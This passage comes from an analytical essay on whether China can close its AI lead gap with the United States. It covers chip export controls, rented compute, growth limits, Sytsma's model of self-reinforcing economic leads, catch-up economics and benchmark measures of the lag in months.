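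China therefore still depends on American chips, which 80,000 Hours expects to supply about two-thirds of its AI compute by the end of 2027. In January 2026 the American government approved sales of Nvidia's H200, a good chip one generation behind the best, but Beijing told its AI companies to hold off to protect the domestic industry. The companies instead bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for games and design. IFP points out that H200 exports would also slow the leader, because if the supply of memory is fixed, every 100,000 H200s made for China could delay about 75,000 of the more powerful B200s for other buyers. Such exports would both raise f and lower l.

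Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million) into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Enforcement can reduce smuggling quickly. After Malaysia began to require export permits for AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

### Rented chips and the November rule

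Renting is now the largest channel, according to 80,000 Hours. American rules long barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to Chinese companies but did not clearly stop those companies from using the same chips in data centres abroad. In 2025, four Chinese engineers carried their training data to Malaysia on suitcases full of hard drives, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, and Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes customers who reserve capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could be adding more than 60% to China's compute.

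In mid-November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, issued a rule intended to stop Chinese companies from getting round the limits on physical shipments by renting computing power (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will give a company with a Chinese parent more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Tencent's 15,000 B200s are equivalent to roughly 34,000 H100s, about 45 times the limit.

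National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers installed chips if their use changes. Operators that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten, adds that the rule covers customers who train models on a Chinese company's behalf. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States.

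How much this hurts China depends on how many licences BIS refuses and how many customers hide who they are. If King's 60% figure is right and China lost all of that capacity, R would grow by a factor of 1.6. With f at 4 and l at 3, that would add 1.6 years to the recovery time, whatever R was before. China would lose the capacity within months and could not replace it with Chinese chips for years. When a follower rents its chips or imports them from the leader, the leader controls much of f.

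Money also limits f. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so they have much less to reinvest in chips. AI Futures Project reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones in 2025, and estimates that export controls make their compute around 60% more expensive. Together, these figures imply that Chinese companies could buy about 6.4 times less compute than American ones, close to Epoch's sevenfold gap.

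### What could slow the leader

The leader cannot triple its compute every year indefinitely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Even if each dollar bought 50% more compute every year, tripling compute would require spending to double annually, reaching $8 trillion after three years, about a quarter of America's annual economic output.

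So far there is no sign of a slowdown. Venkat Somala and Josh You at Epoch AI estimate that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips it makes with Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100-equivalents. In that quarter, one American supplier other than Nvidia shipped more than twice what Huawei will produce all year.

Electricity may limit the growth of computing power sooner than money does. *The Mirror Scarcity* (University of Washington, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that the United States will be 47 gigawatts short of power by 2028. China has some 3,400 gigawatts of generating capacity, about two and a half times the American total. If a lack of power cut the leader's annual growth factor, l, from 3 to 2 while the follower's, f, stayed at 4, a 16-fold gap would close in four years instead of 9.6. However, more efficient chips would reduce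 this effect, and Nvidia claims that its new Rubin design delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the previous generation.

### Could the lead reach 12 to 24 months?

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) claims that American laboratories could lead China's by 12 to 24 months. Such a lead would require an end to distillation, and policymakers would have to close the loopholes involving smuggled chips, foreign data centres and chipmaking equipment. In the paper's favourable scenario, China would not match the models that American laboratories release in 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic expects the lead to last because more chips allow more experiments and so better algorithms, and this advantage would compound as AI took over research.

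Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter chip controls as well as in preventing copying, since the controls would hurt cheaper Chinese competitors and leave more chips for American buyers. The paper also gives no calculation for its estimated lead of 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that, with stronger restrictions, America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. That advantage equals a lead of 11 months at IFP's recent rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, or 16 months at the 4.5 months per doubling that IFP's August figures imply. A 24-month lead would need a gap of about 40-fold at the slower rate and about 170-fold at the faster one. The lower half of Anthropic's range is therefore plausible on compute alone, but the upper half requires the algorithmic advantage to compound as Anthropic expects.

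Outside assessments support the direction of the claim more than its size. Blablová and Rahman expect China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade, unless export controls erode or China solves several technical problems in record time. AI Futures Project's scenario for the late 2020s puts China only three to six months behind through 2028, because AI Futures Project assumes that enforcement stays poor and that China concentrates its compute. It thinks strict enforcement could turn a slight American lead that disappears by 2030 into a strong one that lasts past 2035. But AI Futures Project and IFP both argue for tighter controls, so their agreement with Anthropic is not entirely independent.

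### Ways round the shortage

A follower could narrow the gap by pooling its chips. In the AI Futures Project scenario, China gathers two-thirds of its compute in one national project, while American chips stay divided among rival companies. The Chinese project has 10% of the world's compute and the leading American one has 15% to 20%, so R falls to between 1.5 and 2. Epoch's newer estimate puts China's total share at 10% instead of 15%, which would make R between 2.2 and 3. This is the strongest of the objections because pooling removes most of the gap without any new chips.

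Companies that gave up their chips to a pool would lose the capacity to serve customers. Some of the hardware is also hard to combine, since Huawei's software is less reliable than Nvidia's. The mismatch matters most for large training runs. A million separate AI researchers are easier to spread over mismatched data centres, so pooling probably works better in a takeoff than it would today. But pooling can lower R only once. If f is still below l, the gap starts to widen again the following year. The leader can pool too, and if one American project had two-thirds of the American chips, R would be back at about 7.

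Better algorithms are another way to get more out of scarce chips, and Chinese developers have had to look for them. Chan told Congress that they rely heavily on designs that use only part of a model for each word, and that DeepSeek has developed its own method for reducing computation and memory use. Small models can also do well with carefully selected training data. Stanford HAI reports that this is how OLMo 3.1 Think 32B achieves results comparable to those of xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters.

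A follower would need algorithms 16 times as efficient as the leader's, though, to make up for a 16-fold gap in computing power. If efficiency triples every year, that means a lead of two and a half years in algorithms. The follower would have to build that lead with fewer experiments and then keep it secret, but Chinese developers publish much of their best work. More plausibly, the follower's discoveries would make both sides more efficient and leave R unchanged.

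In AI Futures Project's model, a thousand times as many researchers, each as good as the best people in the field, speed up progress only 25-fold because they run short of compute. The project concludes that a Chinese advantage of two to four times in human talent would make little difference. That seems to understate the advantage's present effect, since four times the talent would nearly double the pace if each doubling of staff brought the same proportional gain. But the advantage fades once AI does the research, because each side's workforce then depends on its chips.

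Cheap power helps a follower that has chips ready to switch on. If the estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents in China used as much power per H100-equivalent as Huawei's Horinger site, they would draw about 6 gigawatts, less than 2% of the generating capacity that China added in 2024. Power lets Huawei link many weaker chips into one system, such as its 384-chip CloudMatrix, instead of waiting for better ones. But linking chips does not reduce the need for memory, which Huawei lacks.

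Finally, the leader may get less and less from its extra compute. A ceiling on software progress would have this effect, but it would let the follower catch up without more chips only if the ceiling did not rise with compute.

### Months, years or a decade

In a takeoff of a few months, a follower would have to rely on the chips and algorithms it already had. A national project that had already pooled its chips might be able to tolerate having two or three times less computing power than the leader. An early ceiling on software progress could also save the follower, if the leader did nothing decisive first. Spare power and half-built chip factories would not help. A follower that started pooling chips after takeoff began would probably be too late, since pooling takes about a year even in the AI Futures Project scenario, which assumes that China moves quickly.

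If takeoff lasts two to five years, there is time to pool chips and to finish data centres and factories already under construction. A follower with a 16-fold gap still could not catch up, because it would have to multiply its compute by between 5 and 12 every year. With a twofold gap, it would need to multiply its compute by between 3.4 and 4.2 every year. China might manage that with foreign chips, but the leader would have strong reason to withhold them. Pooling can therefore help the follower stay close for a while, and its other hope is that a shortage of money or power slows the leader.

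Over a decade, most of the objections become serious. At three times a year, compute would grow 59,000-fold in ten years, which is not credible, so l must fall a long way. Cheap power and a mature chip industry would then matter. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* gives China a "very serious chance" of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because it may have EUV machines by then and will not face the same power limits. AI Futures Project agrees that an intelligence explosion in the 2030s would favour China. It thinks China could make significant amounts of its own chips in the early 2030s if sanctions stay leaky, though strict enforcement could delay independence until late in the decade.

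Beijing's decision to hold back H200 purchases suits that longer timetable, because it gives up compute now for a stronger domestic industry later. This may well work if takeoff takes ten years, but if it takes two, China will have turned away chips when it needed them most, to protect factories that cannot replace them in time.

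## A two-country model of leads that close and leads that grow

Chips, research and copying also affect one another. A leader whose AI earns more can buy more chips, run more AI on them, learn from running it and build better models, while imitation narrows the lead. In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), RAND economist Tobias Sytsma combines these effects in one model to find when a temporary lead in AGI closes and when it keeps growing. He calls a growing lead a decisive economic advantage if it reinforces itself and nothing the follower can realistically do would restore the balance in time. The term adapts Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but it concerns income and does not imply that the leader can or will dominate anyone by force.

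Historically, followers have mostly caught up with leaders. In a newsletter summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma points out that imitation and diffusion closed both Britain's lead in machinery and America's in semiconductors. The model is a way to ask what would have to be different about AI for a leader to stay ahead.

### The three gaps

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or groups of countries. Sytsma compares them on the quality of their AI technology, how widely their economies deploy AI, and how much hardware they have to run it. He measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two sides. A log gap of 0 means the two sides are equal. A gap of 0.7 means the leader is ahead by a factor of two, 1.6 by a factor of five, and 4.6 by a factor of a hundred. Doubling a log gap squares the ratio, so a twofold lead becomes fourfold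 and a tenfold lead becomes a hundredfold.

Let x, z and h be the log gaps in technology, deployment and hardware, and y the log gap in income per person. Each year they change at these rates:

dx/dt = φ + λ₁·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λ₂·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λ₃·h

| Term | What it stands for | Range of values |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | The leader's head start in research, deployment and hardware, for example through better laboratories, lighter regulation or control of supply chains. It fades after a set time | 0 to 1 each |
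| λ₁ | The effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if imitation closes the gap, positive if better AI helps the leader build still better AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| β | Learning by doing: running AI at scale produces data and experience that improve it | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | The effect of technology on deployment: better AI is cheaper and more reliable, so more of the economy uses it | 0 to 1 |
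| λ₂ | The rate at which saturation and imitation close the deployment gap | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| τ | The brake on deployment when there is too little hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | The rate at which extra income turns into extra hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| λ₃ | The rate at which the follower's own building and technology transfer close the hardware gap | −0.37 to −0.1 |

The expression min(z, h) means that a leader learns only from the AI it has the hardware to run. The brake, τ·max(z − h, 0), is zero until the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

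If investors respond quickly to higher productivity, the income gap y equals x + z, or x + h when hardware is short. A leader with twice the technology and twice the deployment then has four times the income per person. If capital responds slowly, only 70% of the log gap appears at once, and the rest follows as the leader builds up its capital. A twofold technology lead would then raise relative income by a factor of 1.6 at first and 2 in the end.

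Sytsma based the range for λ₂ on the spread of smartphones and the range for λ₃ on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The top value of μ corresponds to spending 10% of national income on AI infrastructure, a wartime level of mobilisation. He found no precedent for β and ρ, so he let them take any value from 0 to 1.

### Three ways for a lead to grow

After the head start fades, φ, ξ and ψ are zero, and the remaining terms determine whether the gap closes.

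A lead grows if technology reinforces itself:

λ₁ > 0.

This is the intelligence explosion route. Within Sytsma's ranges, any positive value is enough, because β and ρ are never negative and therefore cannot narrow the technology gap.

If λ₁ is negative and hardware is plentiful, a lead can still grow through a deployment flywheel. Deployment improves technology, and better technology spreads deployment. The lead grows if

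β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂.

The left side is the strength of the loop, and the right side is the strength of the imitation and saturation that work against it. If imitation and saturation each close their gap by about 20% a year, the right side is 0.04, and the lead grows as long as β and ρ are both above 0.2.

When hardware is short, the leader cannot deploy more AI until it has bought more chips, so the loop runs through its income. It reinvests in hardware, deploys more AI, learns from it and earns more. The lead grows if

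β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ).

In one of Sytsma's illustrative scenarios, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ are all −0.15, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4 and μ is 0.05. With unlimited hardware the lead would grow, because 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, more than 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. With a hardware shortage it stays bounded, because 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, less than 0.15 × 0.10 = 0.015. The shortage protects the follower by preventing the leader from using its better technology at full scale, but this protection fails if the leader reinvests enough. If the leader reinvested twice as much, so that μ was 0.1, the lead would grow despite the shortage, because 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, more than 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.0075.

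Slow capital does not change any of these conditions. It delays the growth of the income gap but does not prevent it.

### What the simulations produced

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of the model, each covering 20 years, and drew the uncertain parameters uniformly at random from a range. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and capital adjusted quickly or slowly, giving eight combinations with 500 runs each. He counted a lead as extreme if the leader's income per person reached 100 times the follower's. To reach that ratio from equal incomes in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. If that leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire income.

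| Head start | Leads that close (fast / slow capital) | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

In the remaining 16% to 38% of runs, depending on the combination, the lead grows but does not reach a hundredfold by year 20. On average it hardly grows, and the leader ends up only about 1.3 times as rich as the follower. Sytsma classes these runs as divergent, which is correct because the lead does grow, but many followers could tolerate a 30% gap for two decades.

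About a fifth of leads close whether the head start lasts three months or two years. The model is linear, so its coefficients determine whether a gap grows, regardless of the gap's initial size. The head start does affect how large the gap becomes. Doubling all the log gaps at the end of the head start doubles them at every later date, so a final gap that would have been tenfold becomes hundredfold.

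Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λ₁. In another 80, the leader reached that gap by reinvesting its income in hardware, and in the remaining two, through the deployment flywheel alone. The flywheel rarely produces so large a gap by itself because hardware soon limits deployment, and reinvestment then drives the lead. The 96% somewhat overstates the role of self-reinforcing technology, since Sytsma counted every run with a positive λ₁ in that category, even if the other loops also contributed.

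A hundredfold gap also tended to open sooner with self-reinforcing technology. The median time was about 10 years, though some runs took only three, compared with about 14.5 years without it.

### How much the assumptions determine

These shares are not probabilities, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts. Technology reinforces itself in about 62% of runs because he drew λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, and five-eighths of that range lies above zero.

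Splitting the results by the sign of λ₁ makes them more useful, because readers can then apply their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcement is. About 78% of the runs with a positive λ₁ reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. At Sytsma's implicit 62% chance of self-reinforcement, half of all runs reach a hundredfold gap. The share falls to 24% if the chance is 25%, and to 13% if it is 10%. These figures still assume that Sytsma's ranges are right apart from the balance between positive and negative values of λ₁.

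The upper limit of 0.50 rests on several assumptions. Sytsma starts from Eth and Davidson's estimate that software efficiency doubles about every six months, a logarithmic growth rate of 1.4 a year. He assumes automated research makes software progress four times as fast, so the leader gains an extra 3 × 1.4 = 4.2 a year. He also assumes that half of software progress counts towards the quality of an economy's technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up survives imitation. The result is 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

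He supports the half with evidence that algorithms account for roughly 40% to 60% of frontier progress, but he gives no evidence for the quarter. The quarter is the model's most important number for a fast follower because it measures how well copying works. If copying recovered the whole speed-up, automated research would not widen the gap. If the leader withheld its models and the follower could copy nothing, the same calculation would give 2.1 instead of 0.53.

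The calculation also does not quite match the equation in which Sytsma uses it. It gives a fixed amount, 0.53, by which the log gap grows each year regardless of the gap's size, but in the equation λ₁ multiplies the gap. The two agree only when the log gap is 1, which is a lead of about 2.7 times. For smaller leads, the leader's boost from automation in the model is smaller than the calculation implies, and for larger leads it is bigger.

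Even at the top value of λ₁, 0.5, the gap grows slowly compared with a takeoff of months. The log gap doubles about every 1.4 years from this term alone, and a twofold technology lead takes almost four years to become a hundredfold one. In the example based on Forethought's figures, where a leader automates its research six months early and works eight times as fast, the log gap doubles about every two months. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because software efficiency is a narrower measure than the technology of a whole economy. But a follower should read Sytsma's results as a study of a contest lasting a decade or two, with little information about a takeoff that is over within a year.

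The model's other simplifications affect how fast the lead changes more than whether it grows or closes. The model assumes AI can do any job a person can. If people remained useful, extra AI would add less to output while it was still scarce, though Sytsma shows that the lead could still grow. The model also leaves out trade, alliances and any failure to control the AI. It covers income, not military power, so it does not give U, the time a leader needs to turn its capability into an advantage the follower cannot undo. A leader could gain that advantage long before it was a hundred times as rich as the follower.

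### Acting at a fivefold gap

Sytsma also tested whether a follower could wait until the leader was clearly ahead and then respond. He took the runs that ended in a hundredfold gap, paused each one when the leader's income first passed five times the follower's, changed some parameters and continued the run to year 20.

He tried two packages of measures. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's chips and supply chains. Its medium version reduces β and μ by 20%, raises τ by 40%, and lowers λ₁ by 0.04 and λ₃ by 0.02. Ecosystem containment uses standards, procurement rules and similar barriers to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. Its medium version reduces ρ by 20% and β by 10%, and lowers λ₂ by 0.02. The strong versions change the parameters one and a half times as much as the medium versions, and the weak versions half as much.

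| Measures | Self-reinforcing technology: 100-fold gap prevented | Average delay otherwise | Other runs: 100-fold gap prevented | Average delay otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 0.4 years | 30% | 2.6 years |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 0.9 years | 68% | 4.9 years |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 1.3 years | 93% | 6.9 years |
| Containment, strong | 1% | 0.1 years | 19% | 1.3 years |

Sytsma concludes that leads driven by self-reinforcing technology generally resist intervention once established. But this result depends on how large an effect he gives the intervention. Strong denial lowers λ₁ by only 0.06, so a run that starts with a λ₁ of 0.30 still has 0.24 afterwards, and its lead keeps growing almost as before. A measure aimed at the self-reinforcement itself, such as stealing each of the leader's new models, could lower λ₁ much more, but Sytsma did not test a reduction of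 that size.

The 93% also needs some care because it covers only about 80 runs, and "prevented" means that the gap had not reached a hundredfold by year 20. The median lead without self-reinforcement takes about 14.5 years to reach a hundredfold, so a six-year delay is enough to count as prevention. But not all the successes are mere delays, because in 86% of these runs the gap was still below 50-fold at the end.

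When technology reinforced itself, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about 25% of the time if it began early, roughly twice as often as when it began at a fivefold gap. Sytsma infers that timing may matter more than strength. This fits the self-reinforcing runs better than the others, where stronger denial raised the success rate from 30% to 93% and strong denial worked about equally well at any of the earlier starting points.

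Few followers could carry out full-stack denial, because it requires control over the leader's chip supply. Between the United States and China, it is mostly the leader that has such control over the follower. But the equations contain only the gaps between the two sides, so the same parameter changes could also describe a follower that speeds itself up. A lower λ₁ could mean better copying, and a lower λ₃ could mean faster construction of data centres. The test would then show how much more a follower can gain from extra effort when the leader's technology does not improve itself.

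### Does copying get easier with distance?

In Sytsma's equations, imitation closes the same percentage of the log gap each year, however far behind the follower is. He notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, leads that grow without limit in his model would instead level off, though perhaps at a very large gap. Economists have studied whether catching up gets easier as the gap widens since the 1960s, mostly for countries.

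*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) begins with American farmers. Better-educated farmers adopted innovations sooner because they could tell which ones were promising, while less educated farmers sensibly waited to see whether a new method worked for their neighbours. Nelson and Phelps generalised this to the gap between the best available technology and the technology in use.

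In their simplest model, users are a fixed time behind the frontier, and education shortens that time. This gives the formula for a fixed lag, gap = 2^(L/D). They were not satisfied with it, because the delay ought to depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. So they proposed another model, in which the technology in use, A, moves towards the frontier, M, at a speed proportional to the distance:

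dA/dt = c × (M − A).

Here c is the capacity to absorb technology, which increases with education. As the follower falls behind, it has more to copy and grows faster, until it grows as fast as the leader and the relative gap stops widening. If the frontier grows at rate g, the leader's technology level ends up 1 + g/c times the follower's. This ratio is higher when the frontier grows faster, but it is always finite.

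Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, compared this with a model in which distance also makes copying harder, perhaps because the frontier technology does not suit the follower's economy. The follower's growth rate is then

own innovation + c × (1 − A/M).

Copying can add at most c to the follower's growth rate, however far behind it is. The follower keeps up only if its growth from its own innovation plus c exceeds the leader's growth rate. Otherwise the gap grows forever.

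The table shows the long-run gap for three followers that do no research of their own, if the frontier speeds up and each follower's capacity stays the same. Before the speedup, each is a factor of two behind a frontier that doubles every seven months.

| Doubling time of the frontier (months) | Fixed lag | Copying gets easier with distance | Copying adds at most c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
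| 4 | 3.4 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 2 | 11 times | 4.5 times | No limit |
| 1 | 128 times | 8 times | No limit |

If copying gets easier as the gap widens, the follower trails by only a factor of eight even when the frontier doubles every month. If copying can add at most c to the follower's growth rate, the follower keeps falling further behind once the frontier doubles faster than every 3.5 months. Each point of growth from the follower's own research would let it keep up with a frontier that grows one point faster.

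Which outcome occurs depends on the cost of imitation, as Benhabib and Spiegel show. If copying keeps getting cheaper as the follower falls further behind, the gap stays bounded. If the cost never falls below some minimum, the gap can grow without limit. A minimum seems more likely in AI, because a follower always needs chips to run what it copies.

Benhabib and Spiegel tested the two versions on the productivity growth of 84 countries from 1960 to 1995, with the United States as the leader and average years of schooling as the measure of absorptive capacity. The version in which copying adds at most c fitted better. They estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to catch up. Of the 27 countries below that threshold, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years.

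This is moderate support. The paper estimates the threshold from the same growth figures it uses to check it, and it notes that the check is not a formal test. The preference for the capped version was significant only at the 10% level. With added controls for characteristics such as climate, life expectancy and openness to trade, schooling on its own no longer had a significant effect, although the catch-up effect remained. Countries that grow by a few per cent a year may also be a poor guide to laboratories whose products improve several-fold.

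Schooling of this kind is not an obstacle for any country that might build frontier AI. By 1995, only Mali, Mozambique, Nepal and Niger were still below the threshold. But the threshold depends on the leader, which matters more to a fast follower. The threshold rose from 1.78 to 1.95 years over the period because Americans had become better educated, so a country could fall below it without its own schooling declining. In a takeoff, the leader's growth rate would rise much faster than that, and a follower that had kept up for years could start falling behind the frontier even though its engineers and data centres were as good as ever.

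Nelson and Phelps also found that education is more valuable when the frontier moves faster. By the same reasoning, the engineers and chips that a follower uses to reproduce other people's work become more valuable as progress accelerates. But it takes years to train engineers and build chip factories, so a follower would need most of both before the takeoff begins.

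## What a follower can measure, and what the readings show

If most of a follower's engineers and chips have to be in place before a takeoff begins, the follower needs early warning that its strategy is failing. The obvious measure is its lag behind the leader. Several organisations and bloggers estimated that China trailed the United States by between about one and eight months in 2026. Newspapers also reported a gap of 3% and a lag of nine months.

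### The lag in months

The seven-month lag used in earlier sections comes from Epoch AI. For each day since 2023, Epoch takes the best score that any Chinese model has reached on its index and counts the time since the best American model last scored the same or lower, treating scores within one point as equal. In the edition that covers models up to December 2025, the lag averages seven months and ranges from four to fourteen. The lag reached fourteen months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

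Measured daily, the lag rises by a month every month until a better Chinese model comes out, and then it drops. In the second half of 2025 it mostly rose. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145.3 in July, and Qwen3-Max in September, Kimi K2 Thinking in November and DeepSeek-V3.2 in December all scored about the same. No Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April, so by mid-December the lag was eight months. scaling01 calculated the 4.4 to 5.3 months for Kimi K3 just after Moonshot announced the model, when the lag is at its lowest. Timing therefore explains part of the difference between Epoch's seven months and scaling01's estimate, and a follower should compare one release day with another.

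CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. Like Epoch, CAISI combines many tests into one ability score. It used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave equal weight to hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI belongs to one side of the contest, and outsiders cannot check its private tests. But it committed to a list of tests in advance, ran the model with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's results to rule out a faulty set-up. CAISI had judged Kimi K2 Thinking the best Chinese model in November 2025, and CAISI (2026) thought Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download)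 when it came out in June 2026. Both also trailed the American frontier.

AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, measures only hacking ability, comparing open-weight models with closed ones. It uses 70 separate tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, the open models trailed by about four months on the separate tasks and seven on the network, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI trusts the seven-month figure less because it has few such scenarios, and because a model that knows how to hack may still fail by losing track of a long plan. By November 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind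 on cyber*, from Epoch, had reported a similar lag for Zhipu's newer GLM-5.3.

The choice of tests matters most, as the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show. DeepSeek itself put the model three to six months behind, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

| Basis for the comparison | American models of similar ability | Lag |
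|---|---|---|
| Tests that DeepSeek chose, as CAISI reads them | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| DeepSeek's own judgement | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 to 6 months |
| AISI's separate hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
| AISI's simulated network | None as weak among those compared; it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 7 months or more |
| CAISI's 16 benchmarks | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

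A follower that believed the two-month figure would think it had nearly caught up. But CAISI finds that the American lead tends to be about eight months throughout its series, so by that measure the gap had stayed about the same.

### Three per cent and nine months

In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 3%. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports that the figure had been 15% earlier in the year and 9% in May, and *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) gives the June figure. Stanford's AI Index reported a gap of 2.7% in March. The two series differ for the spring by a factor of at least three, so such a percentage depends heavily on which tests go into it.

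Even on one set of tests, a percentage does not convert into months. CAISI's statistical model shows why. In it, the probability p that a model solves a task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)),

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. A given difference in ability then multiplies the odds of success, p/(1 − p), by the same factor on every task. CAISI's scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro imply that the American model's odds are about 13 times as high. The table applies that factor to tests of different difficulty.

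| Follower's score | Leader's score | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 |
| 90% | 99.2% | 9 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 5% | 41% | 36 |
| 1% | 12% | 11 |

The leader's advantage is identical in every row, but the gap in points nearly vanishes when the test is too easy for both models and narrows when it is too hard for both. If both models improved equally and the follower's score on an ageing test rose from 90% to 97%, the gap would fall from nine points to three. Bloomberg's figure fell from 9% to 3% between May and October, so the whole fall could have happened without any catching up. It may not have, though, since Chinese models also improved a great deal in those months.

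CAISI's real scores follow the same pattern, though less neatly than the formula. On a set of graduate-level science questions and three mathematics competitions, GPT-5.5 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by an average of 3 points. On an abstract reasoning test, a programming test and a hacking test, its average lead was 35 points. CAISI's own programming test had never been public, and only a few outsiders had seen the abstract reasoning questions.

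Keeping tests private matters because developers can train towards tests they have seen, even unintentionally. Havard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The same article reports that GLM-5.2 was 17% behind by score and about four months behind by date on Artificial Analysis's public index.

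The nine-month figure that Tom's Hardware published in November 2026 is a projection. In September, Mozilla had estimated that open-weight models trailed by three to six months, or about four according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The November article adds the possible effect of the tighter chip rules and distillation defences. As evidence it cites Artificial Analysis's index, on which Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, or 28% less. But Fable 5.2 was new, and Artificial Analysis had just added tests on which Chinese models did worse. Nobody can tell from the two scores how much each change contributed. The article also treats Epoch's six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in general intelligence, but Epoch measured only hacking.

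Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that every benchmark is a product of its era, so a single set cannot track the gap for years. Epoch and CAISI deal with this by estimating the difficulty of each test and placing all models on one scale of ability. They can then add new tests without breaking the series, provided enough models take both old and new ones.

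Kimi K3 shows how relying on the first available results can mislead people. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), published on 17 July, the day after the announcement, cited a ranking in which the model had overtaken Claude Opus 4.8. K3 also beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot listed, but, as scaling01 noted, the list contained no hacking tests and no serious mathematics. On Artificial Analysis's index, which gives 58% of its weight to short programming jobs and tasks for agents, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. On Epoch's hardest mathematics problems, it did worse than the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi judged it at least four months behind overall and guessed six.

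All these comparisons use publicly released models, and most hacking comparisons are between open and closed models rather than Chinese and American ones. This proxy has misled little so far, because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open and the best American ones are closed. It will mislead more if other Chinese developers follow Alibaba, which kept its Qwen 4 closed.

The evidence for 2026 puts China four to eight months behind the best released American models. For general ability, the lag is more likely to be in the upper half of that range, because the private tests point there and developers have less chance to prepare for them. A follower can trail by 3% in score and by seven months in time, but only the lag measures how much time it has to make up.

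### Six readings to watch

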